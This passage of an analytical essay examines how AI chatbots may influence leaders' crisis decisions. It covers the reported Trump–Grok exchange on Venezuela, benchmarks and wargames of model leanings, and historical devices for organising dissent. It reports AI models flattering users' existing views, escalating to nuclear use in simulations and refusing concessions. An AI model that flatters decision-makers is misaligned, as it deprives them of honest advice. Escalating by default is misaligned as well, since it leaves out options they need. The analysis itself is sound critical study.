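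This is some of the most relevant evidence about people who may one day make military decisions, but it concerns deference to a machine, not susceptibility to flattery. The AI did not know what the cadets thought and did not try to please them. Someone who stands firm when a machine contradicts them may still welcome one that agrees. A leader who readily dismisses contrary advice could be especially vulnerable to a sycophantic adviser, because they would accept only advice that supports their plan.

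### Which results should hold for leaders?

Leaders usually have stronger commitments than the participants in these experiments. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants formed their leanings minutes before the chat, on decisions they had never faced. Eden had wanted Nasser gone for months before the Suez crisis began. The moderating effect is therefore probably weaker for a leader who has already promised voters or allies to act. The effect of sycophancy may also be weaker, since someone who is already certain can't become much more so. Both effects should be stronger early in a crisis, before the leader has said anything in public.

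Leaders also have staff who may already have told them the main arguments on both sides. If the ordinary chatbot moderated choices by supplying arguments that people had missed, it would have less to offer a well-briefed president. It would still reassure the president, so its overall effect could turn from helpful to harmful. Johnson had read Ball's objections at length by July 1965, so a chatbot that repeated them briefly among a longer list of reasons to fight would have told him little new. But for a leader surrounded by yes-men, even a slanted chatbot might be the first adviser to mention 1914.

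Time pressure seems less important here. The chats in the decision experiment changed choices even though they lasted only about three minutes, which a busy leader could spare. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no sign that longer deliberation explained the effect. But their tasks could be described in a few sentences. A prime minister with three minutes to discuss a border crisis may get only as far as the first comparison the model offers and miss the objections that follow.

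The strongest reason to take the results on quarrels seriously is that pride can also influence leaders. A leader who considers backing down in a crisis has to admit a mistake, or appear to, and think about how the other side sees things. People did similar things less after reading agreeable replies. The size of the effect could be quite different for leaders, since a head of government does not apologise to a rival as one would to a sister, and may have good strategic reasons to refuse. But the studies found the effect across people with different personalities and attitudes to AI, and nothing about high office suggests that leaders care less about being right.

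An AI adviser can also affect a leader indirectly, through staff who use it. In a trial by researchers in Anthropic's Fellows programme, 50 practitioners worked with an AI agent that had a randomly assigned leaning. They followed that leaning 86% of the time and seldom mentioned the agent afterwards. The sample was small, and some would probably have chosen the same option anyway. But a random leaning carries no information about which option is better, so the quality of the advice can hardly justify such a high rate of agreement. If officials behave like this, a prime minister could receive a memorandum recommending the 1938 analogy without learning that the analogy came from an AI model.

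Staff may not notice the influence. Researchers had people write about political issues such as the death penalty and fracking with an AI tool that suggested how to continue their sentences. Williams-Ceci, one of the researchers, explained in PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that attitudes shifted even when the analysis included people who had not accepted the suggestions. Seeing the suggestions may therefore be enough to shift attitudes. An aide who rejects a model's draft and writes a new one could still repeat part of its argument.

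Officials might also correct the model's slant, since several of them usually work on a briefing and some will disagree with its conclusion. None of these experiments tested a group of advisers, a decision about war or a historical analogy. A more direct test would give serving or former officials a realistic crisis, ask which option they favour, and then randomly assign them to work with no AI, an ordinary model or a more agreeable one. It should also record how sure they are and what would change their minds, because an AI adviser could make a decision harder to reverse without changing it.

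## What leaders have asked chatbots, and how models answer foreign-policy questions

Few leaders disclose what they ask chatbots, so there is much less evidence about real governments than about volunteers in experiments. The best-documented case involves Donald Trump and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In a TIME profile, *What Trump Has Built*, Cortellessa (2026) reported that Musk came to the Oval Office for a secret meeting in December 2025, and that Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. Goddard (2026) quotes the passage in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots*. Trump was then ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats that he alleged were smuggling drugs, and he asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly called Maduro a repressive dictator with very little support and predicted that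 many Venezuelans would celebrate if he fell. American forces seized Maduro the following month.

### What is on record about Trump and Grok

Most of this story comes from one person. In a follow-up, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, Cortellessa (2026) again attributed the account of the meeting to an official who was present.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
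| Trump questioned Grok for hours | One unnamed official who was present |
| He asked about Maduro's capture, and Grok predicted celebrations | The same official |
| He came away thinking Grok was "ingenious" | Unnamed officials |
| American forces captured Maduro the following month | Public record |
| Grok's answer influenced the decision | Nothing published so far |

Bot Mutiny noted that TIME's profile included no response from the White House, Musk or xAI about the exchange. The official summarized Grok's answer in one sentence, although the conversation lasted for hours. Grok may have added warnings that the official forgot or left out, and the official may have remembered this answer because of what happened a few weeks later.

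*Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), an AFP report in The Korea Times, states that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. Trump also seems to have been leaning towards force before he asked. He was already using it against Venezuelan boats, and the United States had been building up its forces in the Caribbean since August. If Grok had any effect, it may have made him more confident in a plan he already favoured, which is roughly the effect the more agreeable chatbots had on people in experiments.

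### A correct answer can be one-sided

Grok gave Trump a prediction rather than a historical analogy. One advantage is that people could check the prediction within weeks, whereas nobody can check whether a crisis "is" another Munich.

The prediction was at least partly right, since TIME reported that celebrations broke out in the streets after the capture. But the word "many" made it easy to get right. Venezuela has about 28 million people, so a million celebrating would surely count as "many", even if more than 95% of the population did not celebrate. A letter to Trump from two members of Congress mentions only celebrations by Venezuelan exiles in the United States, and people who fled a government are a poor guide to how those who stayed will react to its fall.

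The more important question was who would govern Venezuela after Maduro. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. In the weeks after the capture, the new government had released more than 80 political prisoners, but hundreds of dissidents were still in prison, according to *A Tale of Two Meetings*, a New York Times report in The Nightly. Venezuelans were reporting more repression, including armed men at checkpoints who searched phones for signs of opposition. In July, Trump said Venezuelans were "not really ready" for elections (PBS NewsHour, *Trump says Venezuela is 'not ready yet' for elections*, 2026).

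These events are consistent with what Grok reportedly predicted, since people can celebrate a dictator's fall and then live under his deputy. They also show how an adviser can be accurate about the pleasant part of a plan and leave out the rest. Trump had other sources on what might follow. The Nightly reports that before the capture, CIA analysts and some White House officials argued that the opposition leader María Corina Machado would struggle to consolidate control, and that the officials saw Rodríguez as the most stable near-term option.

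Asking for analogies might have drawn attention to what would happen afterwards, but only if someone compared what caused each outcome. In 1989 the United States invaded Panama to remove its ruler, Manuel Noriega. Many Panamanians celebrated, and the apparent winner of an annulled election took office. In 2003 a crowd in Baghdad cheered as Saddam Hussein's statue came down, and a long insurgency followed. People celebrated in both cases, so no one could tell from a forecast of celebrations in Caracas which case Venezuela would resemble. That depended on who controlled the army, the police and the ministries afterwards.

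The official's summary isn't enough to determine whether Grok's answer was sycophantic. Maduro was unpopular, and Grok might have told an opponent of the raid the same thing. A paired test on the same version of Grok could help to settle the question.

Trump's reported conclusion that Grok was ingenious is more worrying than the prediction itself. Suppose a leader thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be an honest forecaster or a flatterer. In cases where crowds do go on to celebrate, the honest forecaster predicts it 90% of the time. The flatterer, knowing what the leader hopes for, predicts it every time. Once the prediction has come true, the chance that the chatbot is honest is

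$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 47\%$$

When a chatbot correctly predicts good news, that is no reason to think it isn't flattering, because a flatterer would have made the same prediction. Correctly predicting bad news would be much better evidence of honesty. A leader who trusts a chatbot more each time it correctly predicts good news may end up relying on it most when it has never had to deliver bad news.

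### The dispute over the records

On 28 October 2026 Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to Trump to ask whether he had been seeking Grok's advice. In the letter (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026), they told him that the prompts he and his staff had submitted to chatbots for official duties, and the answers they received, belong to the United States and must be preserved. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity as well as Grok, and requested a closed-door briefing by 11 November. According to AFP, they wanted to know about security safeguards, restrictions on submitting classified information, and whether outside companies could see the conversations.

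They relied on the Presidential Records Act, which Congress passed after the Watergate scandal. Under the Act, the public owns the records that a president and his staff create or receive in their official duties. House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Members Robert Garcia and Jamie Raskin Demand White House Preserve Trump's* (2026), a press release, asserts that AI prompts and responses are such records. That seems right for a question about capturing a foreign president. Trump's questions about his legacy might be harder to classify. If the conversation took place on Musk's own account, the White House may not hold a copy.

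AFP reported that a White House official told Politico the administration preserves all records required by law. In the quoted remark, the official neither confirmed nor denied that the conversation happened. The remark also leaves unclear what the law requires, because the administration has been arguing in court that the Act is invalid.

In April the Justice Department concluded that Congress had exceeded its authority in passing the Presidential Records Act. A federal judge, John Bates, ruled on 20 May that the White House must keep complying anyway, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026). He found that the guidance the White House issued after the Justice Department's opinion probably broke the law. His order binds White House staff, but he declined to directly restrict the president or vice-president, the Colorado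 broadcaster KRDO reported, so it does not directly bind the person whose questions to Grok caused the dispute.

The administration appealed, and maintains that papers created in the White House belong to Trump and not to the American people. NPR's Johnson (2026) noted in *Do Americans own the president's papers?* that the case could reach the Supreme Court. Hallas (2026) reported in *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records* that the appeal judges strongly challenged the ownership argument in October. They do not appear to have ruled yet. Democrats won the House in November, which puts Raskin and Garcia in line to chair their committees from January 2027. They could then try to subpoena the conversations instead of asking for them.

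For studying sycophancy, the prompts would be at least as valuable as the answers. "How would Venezuelans react if we captured Maduro?" is a fairly neutral question, while "They'd love us if we got rid of him, wouldn't they?" invites agreement. The official's summary doesn't show which was closer to what Trump said. Even with a full transcript, researchers who wanted to test whether Grok would have answered an opponent of the raid differently would need the version of the model that Trump used, its standing instructions and any information it had stored about him. xAI would probably have these.

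In any case, the public might not see Trump's prompts before 2034, and perhaps not until 2041. His term ends in January 2029, and the Act generally opens a president's records to public requests five years after he leaves office, but lets him restrict some categories, including confidential advice, for up to 12 years.

The letter is partisan, and parts of it go well beyond Grok. Raskin and Garcia cited reports that overreliance on AI contributed to an American strike on an Iranian school that killed more than 100 children, and that the military nearly intercepted a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. AFP noted that neither episode establishes a role for Grok. The intelligence report alleged that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials preparing to intercept it discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified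 the cargo. The episode is still relevant to how AI advice reaches leaders, because a president could have approved the interception without consulting an AI model.

### What other politicians have asked

In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, voluntarily told the business newspaper Dagens Industri that he quite often consulted ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion. For example, he asked them what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. Critics objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT, and his spokesman said he did not give the chatbots sensitive information.

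These are better questions than many leaders would ask. The first asks for precedents, so the answer could easily contain an analogy, and the second invites a challenge. But Kristersson did not publish the conversations, so nobody outside his office can tell whether the chatbots found good precedents, whether his wording revealed what he wanted to do, or whether a contrary answer ever changed his mind.

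The clearest evidence of what a senior politician has asked a chatbot comes from Britain. In March 2025 New Scientist used freedom of information law to obtain ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" meant. He was not a head of government and none of his questions concerned war, but the release included the actual questions and answers. This suggests that a government can disclose at least some such conversations without obvious harm.

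No public record appears to show a chatbot giving a head of government a historical analogy. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the known cases came to light through a leak, an interview and an information request, which reveal very different things. Leaders who talk about their chatbots have reason to mention harmless uses, while officials who talk to reporters are more likely to remember a dramatic one. For now, the claim that flattering analogies from AI models influence leaders is inferred from how models behave and how leaders reason. Yarhi-Milo's warning about presidents is a reasonable forecast, but the Grok case does not confirm it.

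### Do models have leanings of their own?

In their letter, Raskin and Garcia raised a different worry, that an adviser may push its owner's views. They recalled that Musk had Grok altered in 2025 to stop it giving "politically correct" responses, after which the chatbot praised Hitler. A model can also pick up an unintended leaning from its training text or from the way its developers trained it. Such a leaning could matter a good deal if people follow it, as practitioners mostly did in the trial where researchers randomly assigned an AI agent a leaning.

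*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested models for leanings in foreign policy. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran the project with the company Scale AI. Experts wrote 400 scenarios about military escalation, intervention in other countries, international cooperation, and alliances. The researchers varied the countries involved to produce more than 60,000 questions, and models answered each one by choosing from a short list of actions. The questions did not say what the leader hoped to do, so the answers should reflect the model's leaning and not the user's.

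The seven models differed widely. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. All seven treated countries differently to some degree, and often recommended less escalation and intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. A prime minister who asked several of these models the same question could therefore have received noticeably different advice without stating any leaning.

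These rankings are now out of date, because all seven models have newer successors. The general finding that the choice of model affects the advice is more likely to last. A model that gives different countries different advice is not necessarily biased. The United States has more allies to defend than Russia does and far greater means of intervening abroad, so the same action can be more sensible for one than the other. There is also no agreed right amount of escalation to compare the models against.

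Asking models to choose from a list may also exaggerate their leanings. GPT-6 Luna, for instance, was sensitive to loaded wording mainly when it had to pick from fixed options. A leader would normally get several paragraphs with reasons and caveats, and could ask about them.

### Models in simulated crises

Simulations let a crisis develop over several decisions, unlike a single question. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on much of the overall response, but they differed on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The study is one of the few to compare models with people who resemble a leader's advisers.

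Lamparth and colleagues also had the models simulate the discussions among the players. They described the result as a "farcical harmony" in which the simulated players hardly disagreed. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its decisions. A government using these models to rehearse a cabinet argument would have heard little disagreement. The models were from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may be much better at playing people who disagree.

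In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a professor at King's College London, had more recent models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model chose from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model surrendered or fully gave way to its opponent, however badly it was losing, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

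The models were playing a game against an opponent, with no population to lose, and may have treated it as one, so the results don't show that they would advise a real president to use nuclear weapons. They were also making the decisions themselves, which is different from advising someone else. A president who asked the same model whether to use a nuclear weapon would probably get a long list of reasons not to. Still, the models' refusal to give way is relevant to a border crisis, where the prime minister's best option may be a concession that looks like defeat. An adviser that rarely considers concessions would leave out part of what the prime minister needs to know. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since, so the percentages may no longer hold.

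### Telling a model's leaning from a leader's

Tests with no stated preference and paired tests measure different things. Suppose three advisers recommend a response to the border crisis on a scale from 0 (concede) to 10 (attack):

| Adviser | Leader wants to negotiate | Leader states no leaning | Leader wants to fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkish, not sycophantic | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Sycophantic, no leaning of its own | 2 | 5 | 8 |
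| Hawkish and sycophantic | 5 | 7 | 9 |

If $a_f$ is the recommendation to the leader who wants to fight and $a_n$ is the recommendation to the one who wants to negotiate, then in this simple example

$$\text{leaning} = \frac{a_f+a_n}{2}, \qquad \text{sycophancy} = \frac{a_f-a_n}{2}$$

The first adviser has a leaning of 8 and no sycophancy. The second has a leaning of 5, the middle of the scale, and a sycophancy of 3. The CSIS benchmark corresponds to the column with no stated leaning, so it would identify the first adviser as hawkish and find no problem with the second. A paired test that measured only the difference between answers would detect the second adviser's sycophancy but miss the first's hawkishness, so a government choosing an AI adviser needs both tests.

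A prime minister who wants to fight gets an 8 from both of the first two advisers, the hawkish one and the sycophantic one, and can't tell from one conversation whether it reflects the adviser's leaning or the prime minister's own. If the prime minister wanted to negotiate, the hawkish adviser would at least argue against the plan, perhaps for bad reasons, while the sycophantic one would endorse it.

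The neighbour's leader may be consulting a chatbot too. If both leaders want to stand firm and both use the sycophantic adviser, both will get advice to stand firm. The hawkish adviser would give them the same advice even if both were looking for a way out. In a crisis like July 1914, where each side's preparations frighten the other, either kind of adviser could make war more likely. Two governments today might also get their advice from the same model, whereas in 1914 each government had its own generals and diplomats.

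## How governments have tried to build disagreement into advice

Governments worried about agreeable advisers long before chatbots existed. Some have given officials a set of questions to ask about every analogy. Others have changed how a leader's meetings run, or assigned a small office to argue the opposite case. Unlike most of the experiments on AI advice, this evidence comes from real governments, though much of it concerns failures.

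### Questions to ask about an analogy

In 1986 Ernest May and Richard Neustadt published *Thinking in Time*, which sets out nearly a dozen short exercises for using history better. Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, explains that they wanted to slow the "plunge toward action". The main exercises are:

1. Sort the facts of the situation into what is known, what is unclear and what the decision-maker merely presumes.
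2. For every analogy that comes up, list its likenesses to the present and its differences. May advised a group that could not name at least three of each to keep talking.
3. Trace the history of the issue on a timeline, as far back as is practical, asking who, what, where, when and why.
4. Put odds on the expected outcome, and ask what new evidence would change a presumption.

The first exercise matters because an analogy is only as good as the description of the present situation it is compared with. If the prime minister in the border crisis has to list "the neighbour wants the whole country" as "presumed" rather than "known", the analogy with 1938 already looks weaker.

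Neustadt and May named the question about new evidence after Russell Alexander, a public health professor who sat on the committee that advised the American government on vaccines in 1976. Early that year a new influenza virus infected recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. Sencer and Millar (2006) recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that blood tests suggested more than 200 soldiers had caught the virus, and that it resembled the one then thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, which Sencer, then head of the Centers for Disease Control, had pressed for.

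Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, put the death toll of the 1918 pandemic at some 20 million worldwide, including 500,000 Americans. A list of likenesses and differences for March 1976 might have looked like this:

| Likenesses to 1918 | Differences from 1918 |
|---|---|
| The virus resembled the supposed virus of 1918 | One person had died, and nobody had found an outbreak beyond the base |
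| It spread from person to person | Antibiotics could now treat the bacterial pneumonia that killed many victims in 1918 |
| It had killed a young man, as the 1918 virus often did | Manufacturers could make a vaccine before the next flu season |

The similarities showed that another pandemic like the one in 1918 was possible, but not that it was likely. No laboratory test could measure how dangerous the virus was, so its severity belonged under "unclear". The belief that pandemics come in cycles, so experts should expect one, belonged under "presumed".

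Alexander asked his colleagues what information would change their minds, and they avoided the question. He suggested making the vaccine but storing it until a dangerous pandemic was clearly under way. Neustadt and Fineberg found that other members of the committee barely remembered the suggestion because he had made it so mildly.

His opponents made a serious argument that an epidemic might arrive in September or October and spread faster than anyone could vaccinate people from a stockpile. But his question had a usable answer, because the southern hemisphere has its flu season in the middle of the year, and scientists watching it closely saw no epidemic. If the committee had agreed in March that a quiet southern winter would be a reason to wait, it could have reviewed the plan in August. Instead vaccination began in October and reached more than 42 million people, though the pandemic never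 came. Officials stopped the vaccinations in December because of concern that they might be causing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder.

Preparing a vaccine was still a reasonable decision, given the harm another pandemic like 1918's would have done. The mistake was having no plan for stopping. Some of the scientists estimated the odds of an epidemic, but only as a favour to a colleague who was writing a paper. The officials deciding what to do therefore heard that a pandemic was possible, but not whether the chance was 2% or 20%.

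A head of government's staff could do these exercises in an afternoon. However, the person who writes the list also chooses what goes on it. In a June 1965 memorandum, Bundy carefully listed differences between the French and American wars in Vietnam, and he used the list to dismiss the one analogy he disliked. The exercise protects a leader only if someone applies it equally hard to the analogy the leader likes. There is also little evidence that it works. Donato's main example of success is the Cuban missile crisis, which happened 24 years before the book came out.

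### Managing the argument

The political scientist Alexander George thought the president should organise disagreement among advisers. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, George (1972) gave the executive three jobs: making sure all the interesting options have advocates, compensating for inequalities between those advocates, and catching malfunctions in the process before they affect the choice. In one of the nine malfunctions he listed, advisers settle their differences in private and bring the president a unanimous recommendation. In another, only the people who favour a plan have checked the assumptions behind it.

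George also set demanding conditions. The advocates need roughly equal competence, information, staff, status and bargaining skill. The president, or someone acting for them, has to take part to supervise the debate, and there has to be time for it. He wanted a "custodian", normally the national security adviser, to run the process without pushing a policy of their own.

Johnson's discussions in 1965 fell well short of this. Ball could write to the president whenever he liked, but he was one official facing the secretaries of state and defence and the heads of the armed services, who had far larger staffs. Bundy, the natural choice for custodian, was arguing for one of the options. Judged only by the number of views Johnson heard, the process would have seemed to be working.

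George returned to the idea thirty years later with Eric Stern. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002) concludes that such practices had helped to uncover avoidable errors, but that governments had applied them unevenly, which makes them hard to evaluate. George was assessing his own proposal, so the first finding deserves some caution. The custodian is probably the weakest part of the design, because a national security adviser who stops arguing for policies may also lose the influence needed to make powerful ministers follow the rules.

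The psychologist Irving Janis was more worried about friendship and morale than about unequal resources. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) he used the word groupthink for what happens when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop testing their plans. Among his remedies, the leader should:

- keep quiet about his or her own preference at the start
- ask every member to act as a critic, and accept criticism in return
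- set up separate groups to work on the same problem
- bring in outsiders to challenge the group
- give someone the role of devil's advocate at each meeting
- hold a second meeting, after a preliminary decision, to air remaining doubts.

Janis contrasted two decisions by much the same people. Kennedy's advisers approved the landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, and eighteen months later argued seriously about how to respond to the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy stayed away from some of the missile crisis meetings so that his advisers would talk more freely. This is one of the few comparisons in which the leader stays the same and the procedure changes. But Kennedy had also learned from the humiliating failure at the Bay of Pigs, which may have mattered more than the procedure.

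Of these remedies, advising leaders to keep their views to themselves addresses flattery most directly. Prendergast's yes-man needs a hint of what the boss thinks, and a boss who stays quiet gives him fewer hints. But a head of government who has campaigned on a policy, or made speeches about a neighbouring country for years, has already revealed most of what they think about it.

### What the experiments found

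Researchers have tested the devil's advocate more directly than any of the other remedies. Charles Schwenk reviewed the early experiments in 1990 and, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. In *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk report the same advantage over simply taking an expert's recommendation, both for devil's advocacy and for dialectical inquiry, in which someone builds a rival plan from the opposite assumptions and the group debates both plans.

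The psychologist Charlan Nemeth set a harder test by comparing assigned critics with sincere ones. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case, and learned on the first ballot that two of the other three people also favoured a low amount. In one condition, the third person agreed. In the other two, that person argued for a high amount, either apparently out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The experimenters had scripted all the arguments, and the two dissenters used identical words. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

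The sincere dissenter stimulated more original thinking, while the devil's advocate mostly led people to think of further support for the view they already held. In a second experiment, published in 2001, Nemeth and colleagues compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned argument, and one known to believe it. People produced more and better solutions with the sincere dissenter than with any of the three devil's advocates.

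The third kind of devil's advocate argued for what he or she really thought, but being given the role still made the argument less effective. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. This fits an advocate who doesn't believe the argument better than one who does. Perhaps people stop listening for the person's real opinion once they know the role was assigned.

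Schwenk compared having a devil's advocate with having none, while Nemeth compared a devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter, so their results don't contradict each other. Nemeth also measured original thoughts rather than the quality of decisions, and a person can have more original thoughts without making a better decision. A government with no sincere dissenters may still gain something by appointing a critic.

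A dissenter can also help even when wrong, by breaking a group's unanimity. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the length of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer, and went along with it in about 37% of cases. When one of the others gave an answer even further from the truth, the figure fell to about 9%.

These findings apply better to a cabinet than to the leader who chairs it. Asch's participants felt pressure from a majority of equals, as a junior minister might, and a minister who hears one colleague object may be more willing to object too. A president does not face that kind of pressure. The participants in these experiments also had no career at stake and no power to dismiss the dissenter.

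### Israel's review unit

Israel's government has run the longest experiment of this kind. After Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack in October 1973, a commission of inquiry recommended changes to Israel's intelligence services. Military intelligence then set up a review department to question its own assessments. Israelis often call it *ipcha mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely."

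*Intelligence Supervision*, a review published by the Tel Aviv research institute INSS, describes the difficulties that three people who know the department from inside reported in a 2023 book. Critics in the department have to unsettle colleagues whose cooperation they need, and over time they lose access to discussions they could still influence. Analysts often write their conclusions so vaguely, or mix so many together, that the critics have nothing definite to challenge. The department has also become tiny relative to the amount of material it is supposed to check. The insiders found that its effectiveness rose and fell with how much the head of military intelligence trusted the head of the department.

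They don't think the department should be judged by how often it is right, because its purpose is to make analysts compete and show their assumptions. This is a sensible aim, but it is also convenient for a department whose correct warnings may be ignored. *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security*, from Leiden Security and Global Affairs, cites the 2006 Lebanon war as a case in which the devil's advocate had an impact. The department had argued that Hezbollah possessed Iranian missiles that could hit ships, while naval intelligence denied it. Although the department was right, an Israeli warship still sailed along the coast with its anti-missile system switched off, and a missile killed four of the crew.

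By 2023 it had shrunk to a handful of staff, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures*. The prevailing assessment was that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, was deterred and wanted quiet. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, relaying a television report, describes how the head of the unit challenged this four times in a week:

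| Date | What he did |
|---|---|
| 21 September | Circulated a written note |
| 26 September | Circulated a second note |
| 26 September | Made the same argument at the annual strategic assessment |
| 27 September | Repeated it at a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence |

He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. He wrote that both notes went to decision-makers throughout the army and the government. Hamas attacked ten days after the last warning.

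So the unit did its job, but it made no visible difference. However, this account comes from a letter the officer wrote in December, when he had good reason to stress how clearly he had spoken. The word "confrontation" is also broad and could have meant rocket fire, which Israel had dealt with many times. According to The Jerusalem Post, the army's investigation found that the main failure was that nobody at any military or political level had considered a mass invasion. Someone who fully believed the warning might have prepared air defences and left the border much as it was.

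Sincere dissenters fared no better. A sergeant in the signals intelligence unit, known as V, emailed senior officers to warn that Hamas's plan was "no longer a plan only on paper". IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes a lieutenant colonel's reply that V's warnings sounded "imaginary". According to Lawfare, young women who watched the border had reported suspicious activity over the course of a year, including attempts to disable cameras. These people believed what they were saying and had more specific evidence than the review unit, but they lacked rank. Nemeth's participants heard a dissenter who was their equal, so her results can't show how senior officers will treat a sincere dissenter of lower rank.

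In *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026), Uri Bar-Joseph, a historian of the 1973 failure, says that many people in military intelligence warned of the danger in 1973 and their chief ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. On his account, Israel had more disagreement before it created an office to provide it, which counts against the whole reform. The office didn't necessarily cause the decline, but it may have let other analysts feel that questioning assumptions was someone else's job.

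Officials also remembered 1973, but they did not recognise that the analogy applied to their own situation. The attack came a day after the fiftieth anniversary, when senior officers had been giving speeches about how thoroughly intelligence had changed. Bar (2024) notes in *7 October* that two weeks beforehand the commander of V's unit had circulated a letter warning that the error could happen again.

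### How dissent becomes a ritual

A leader can listen to a critic without changing course. James Thomson, who had worked in Johnson's White House, wrote in 1968 that this happened to Ball. By Thomson's account, Ball's colleagues encouraged him to be the house devil's advocate on Vietnam, which let him feel he had done his duty and let them feel they had heard the other side.

Discounting an official critic can be rational rather than cynical. Suppose an intelligence service produces 100 important assessments, of which 5 are wrong. A devil's advocate who contradicts all of them is right 5% of the time. A busy prime minister soon learns to skim the objections, and the five correct ones look like all the others. If the critic instead challenges only 10 assessments, including 4 of the 5 errors, the objections are right 40% of the time and deserve a careful reading. But choosing those 10 takes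 judgement about which assessments are weak, so the critic has to become more like a sincere dissenter.

American officials raised this problem when they considered copying the idea. The 1973 war had surprised them too, and William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wanted an automatic challenge to the consensus. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes how officials responded. George Carver, a senior official, replied in a memorandum titled "Devilish Advocacy" that majorities are sometimes wrong, but that it is rash to assume they always are. Others objected that role-playing pushes the advocate into increasingly extreme positions. One asked what a policymaker was supposed to do with a contrary view that the agencies did not believe.

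The staff who studied the idea in 1974 noticed that the versions managers found most acceptable were generally the least likely to have any real effect. The simplest explanation of why dissent becomes a ritual is probably that the officials a critic would challenge also help design the critic's job, and they prefer a version that gives them little trouble. In February 1975 Colby received a compromise under which a senior officer would argue the other side only when a paper was unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do serious harm if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on it.

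Two days after the attacks of September 2001, the CIA's director revived the idea by ordering the creation of a "Red Cell", a small group outside the main analytic offices with instructions to provoke thought. Marchio considers it a success. But it was already operating when the agencies wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and a presidential commission later called for contrarian groups "licensed to be troublesome". Leaders can easily enjoy papers like the Red Cell's and then ignore them, because the papers openly aim to provoke rather than to give an authoritative view.

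People can also use a formal challenge to promote a view they already hold. In 1976 the CIA let a team of outsiders under the historian Richard Pipes write a rival assessment of Soviet objectives. Opponents of détente, the policy of easing relations with Moscow, had pressed for the exercise. The team produced a polemic for a harder line, and someone promptly leaked it. A leader who can choose the challengers can likewise get the answer he or she wanted and present it as independent criticism.

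### When challenge has changed a decision

Cases in which a dissenter changed a leader's mind are hard to find, partly because avoided disasters don't lead to inquiries. The Cuban missile crisis is the best documented. Kennedy first leaned towards an air strike, but some advisers compared a surprise attack on Cuba to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. Donato credits this analogy with turning Kennedy against a sudden strike, and notes that the group considered and dropped other comparisons, such as Suez and the Berlin blockade. Kennedy also had practical reasons, since his military advisers could not promise that bombing would destroy every missile.

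Pearl Harbor was an unflattering analogy because it compared the United States to Japan. It may have succeeded because one of the people who raised it was the president's brother, whose loyalty he did not doubt. The finding about trust in the Israeli review department is consistent with this explanation. Kennedy also had nearly a week before he had to say anything in public, and the critics of an air strike could offer him a blockade as a way to act without bombing. By contrast, Ball's alternative in 1965 was a compromise that Johnson would have had to argue was not a defeat.

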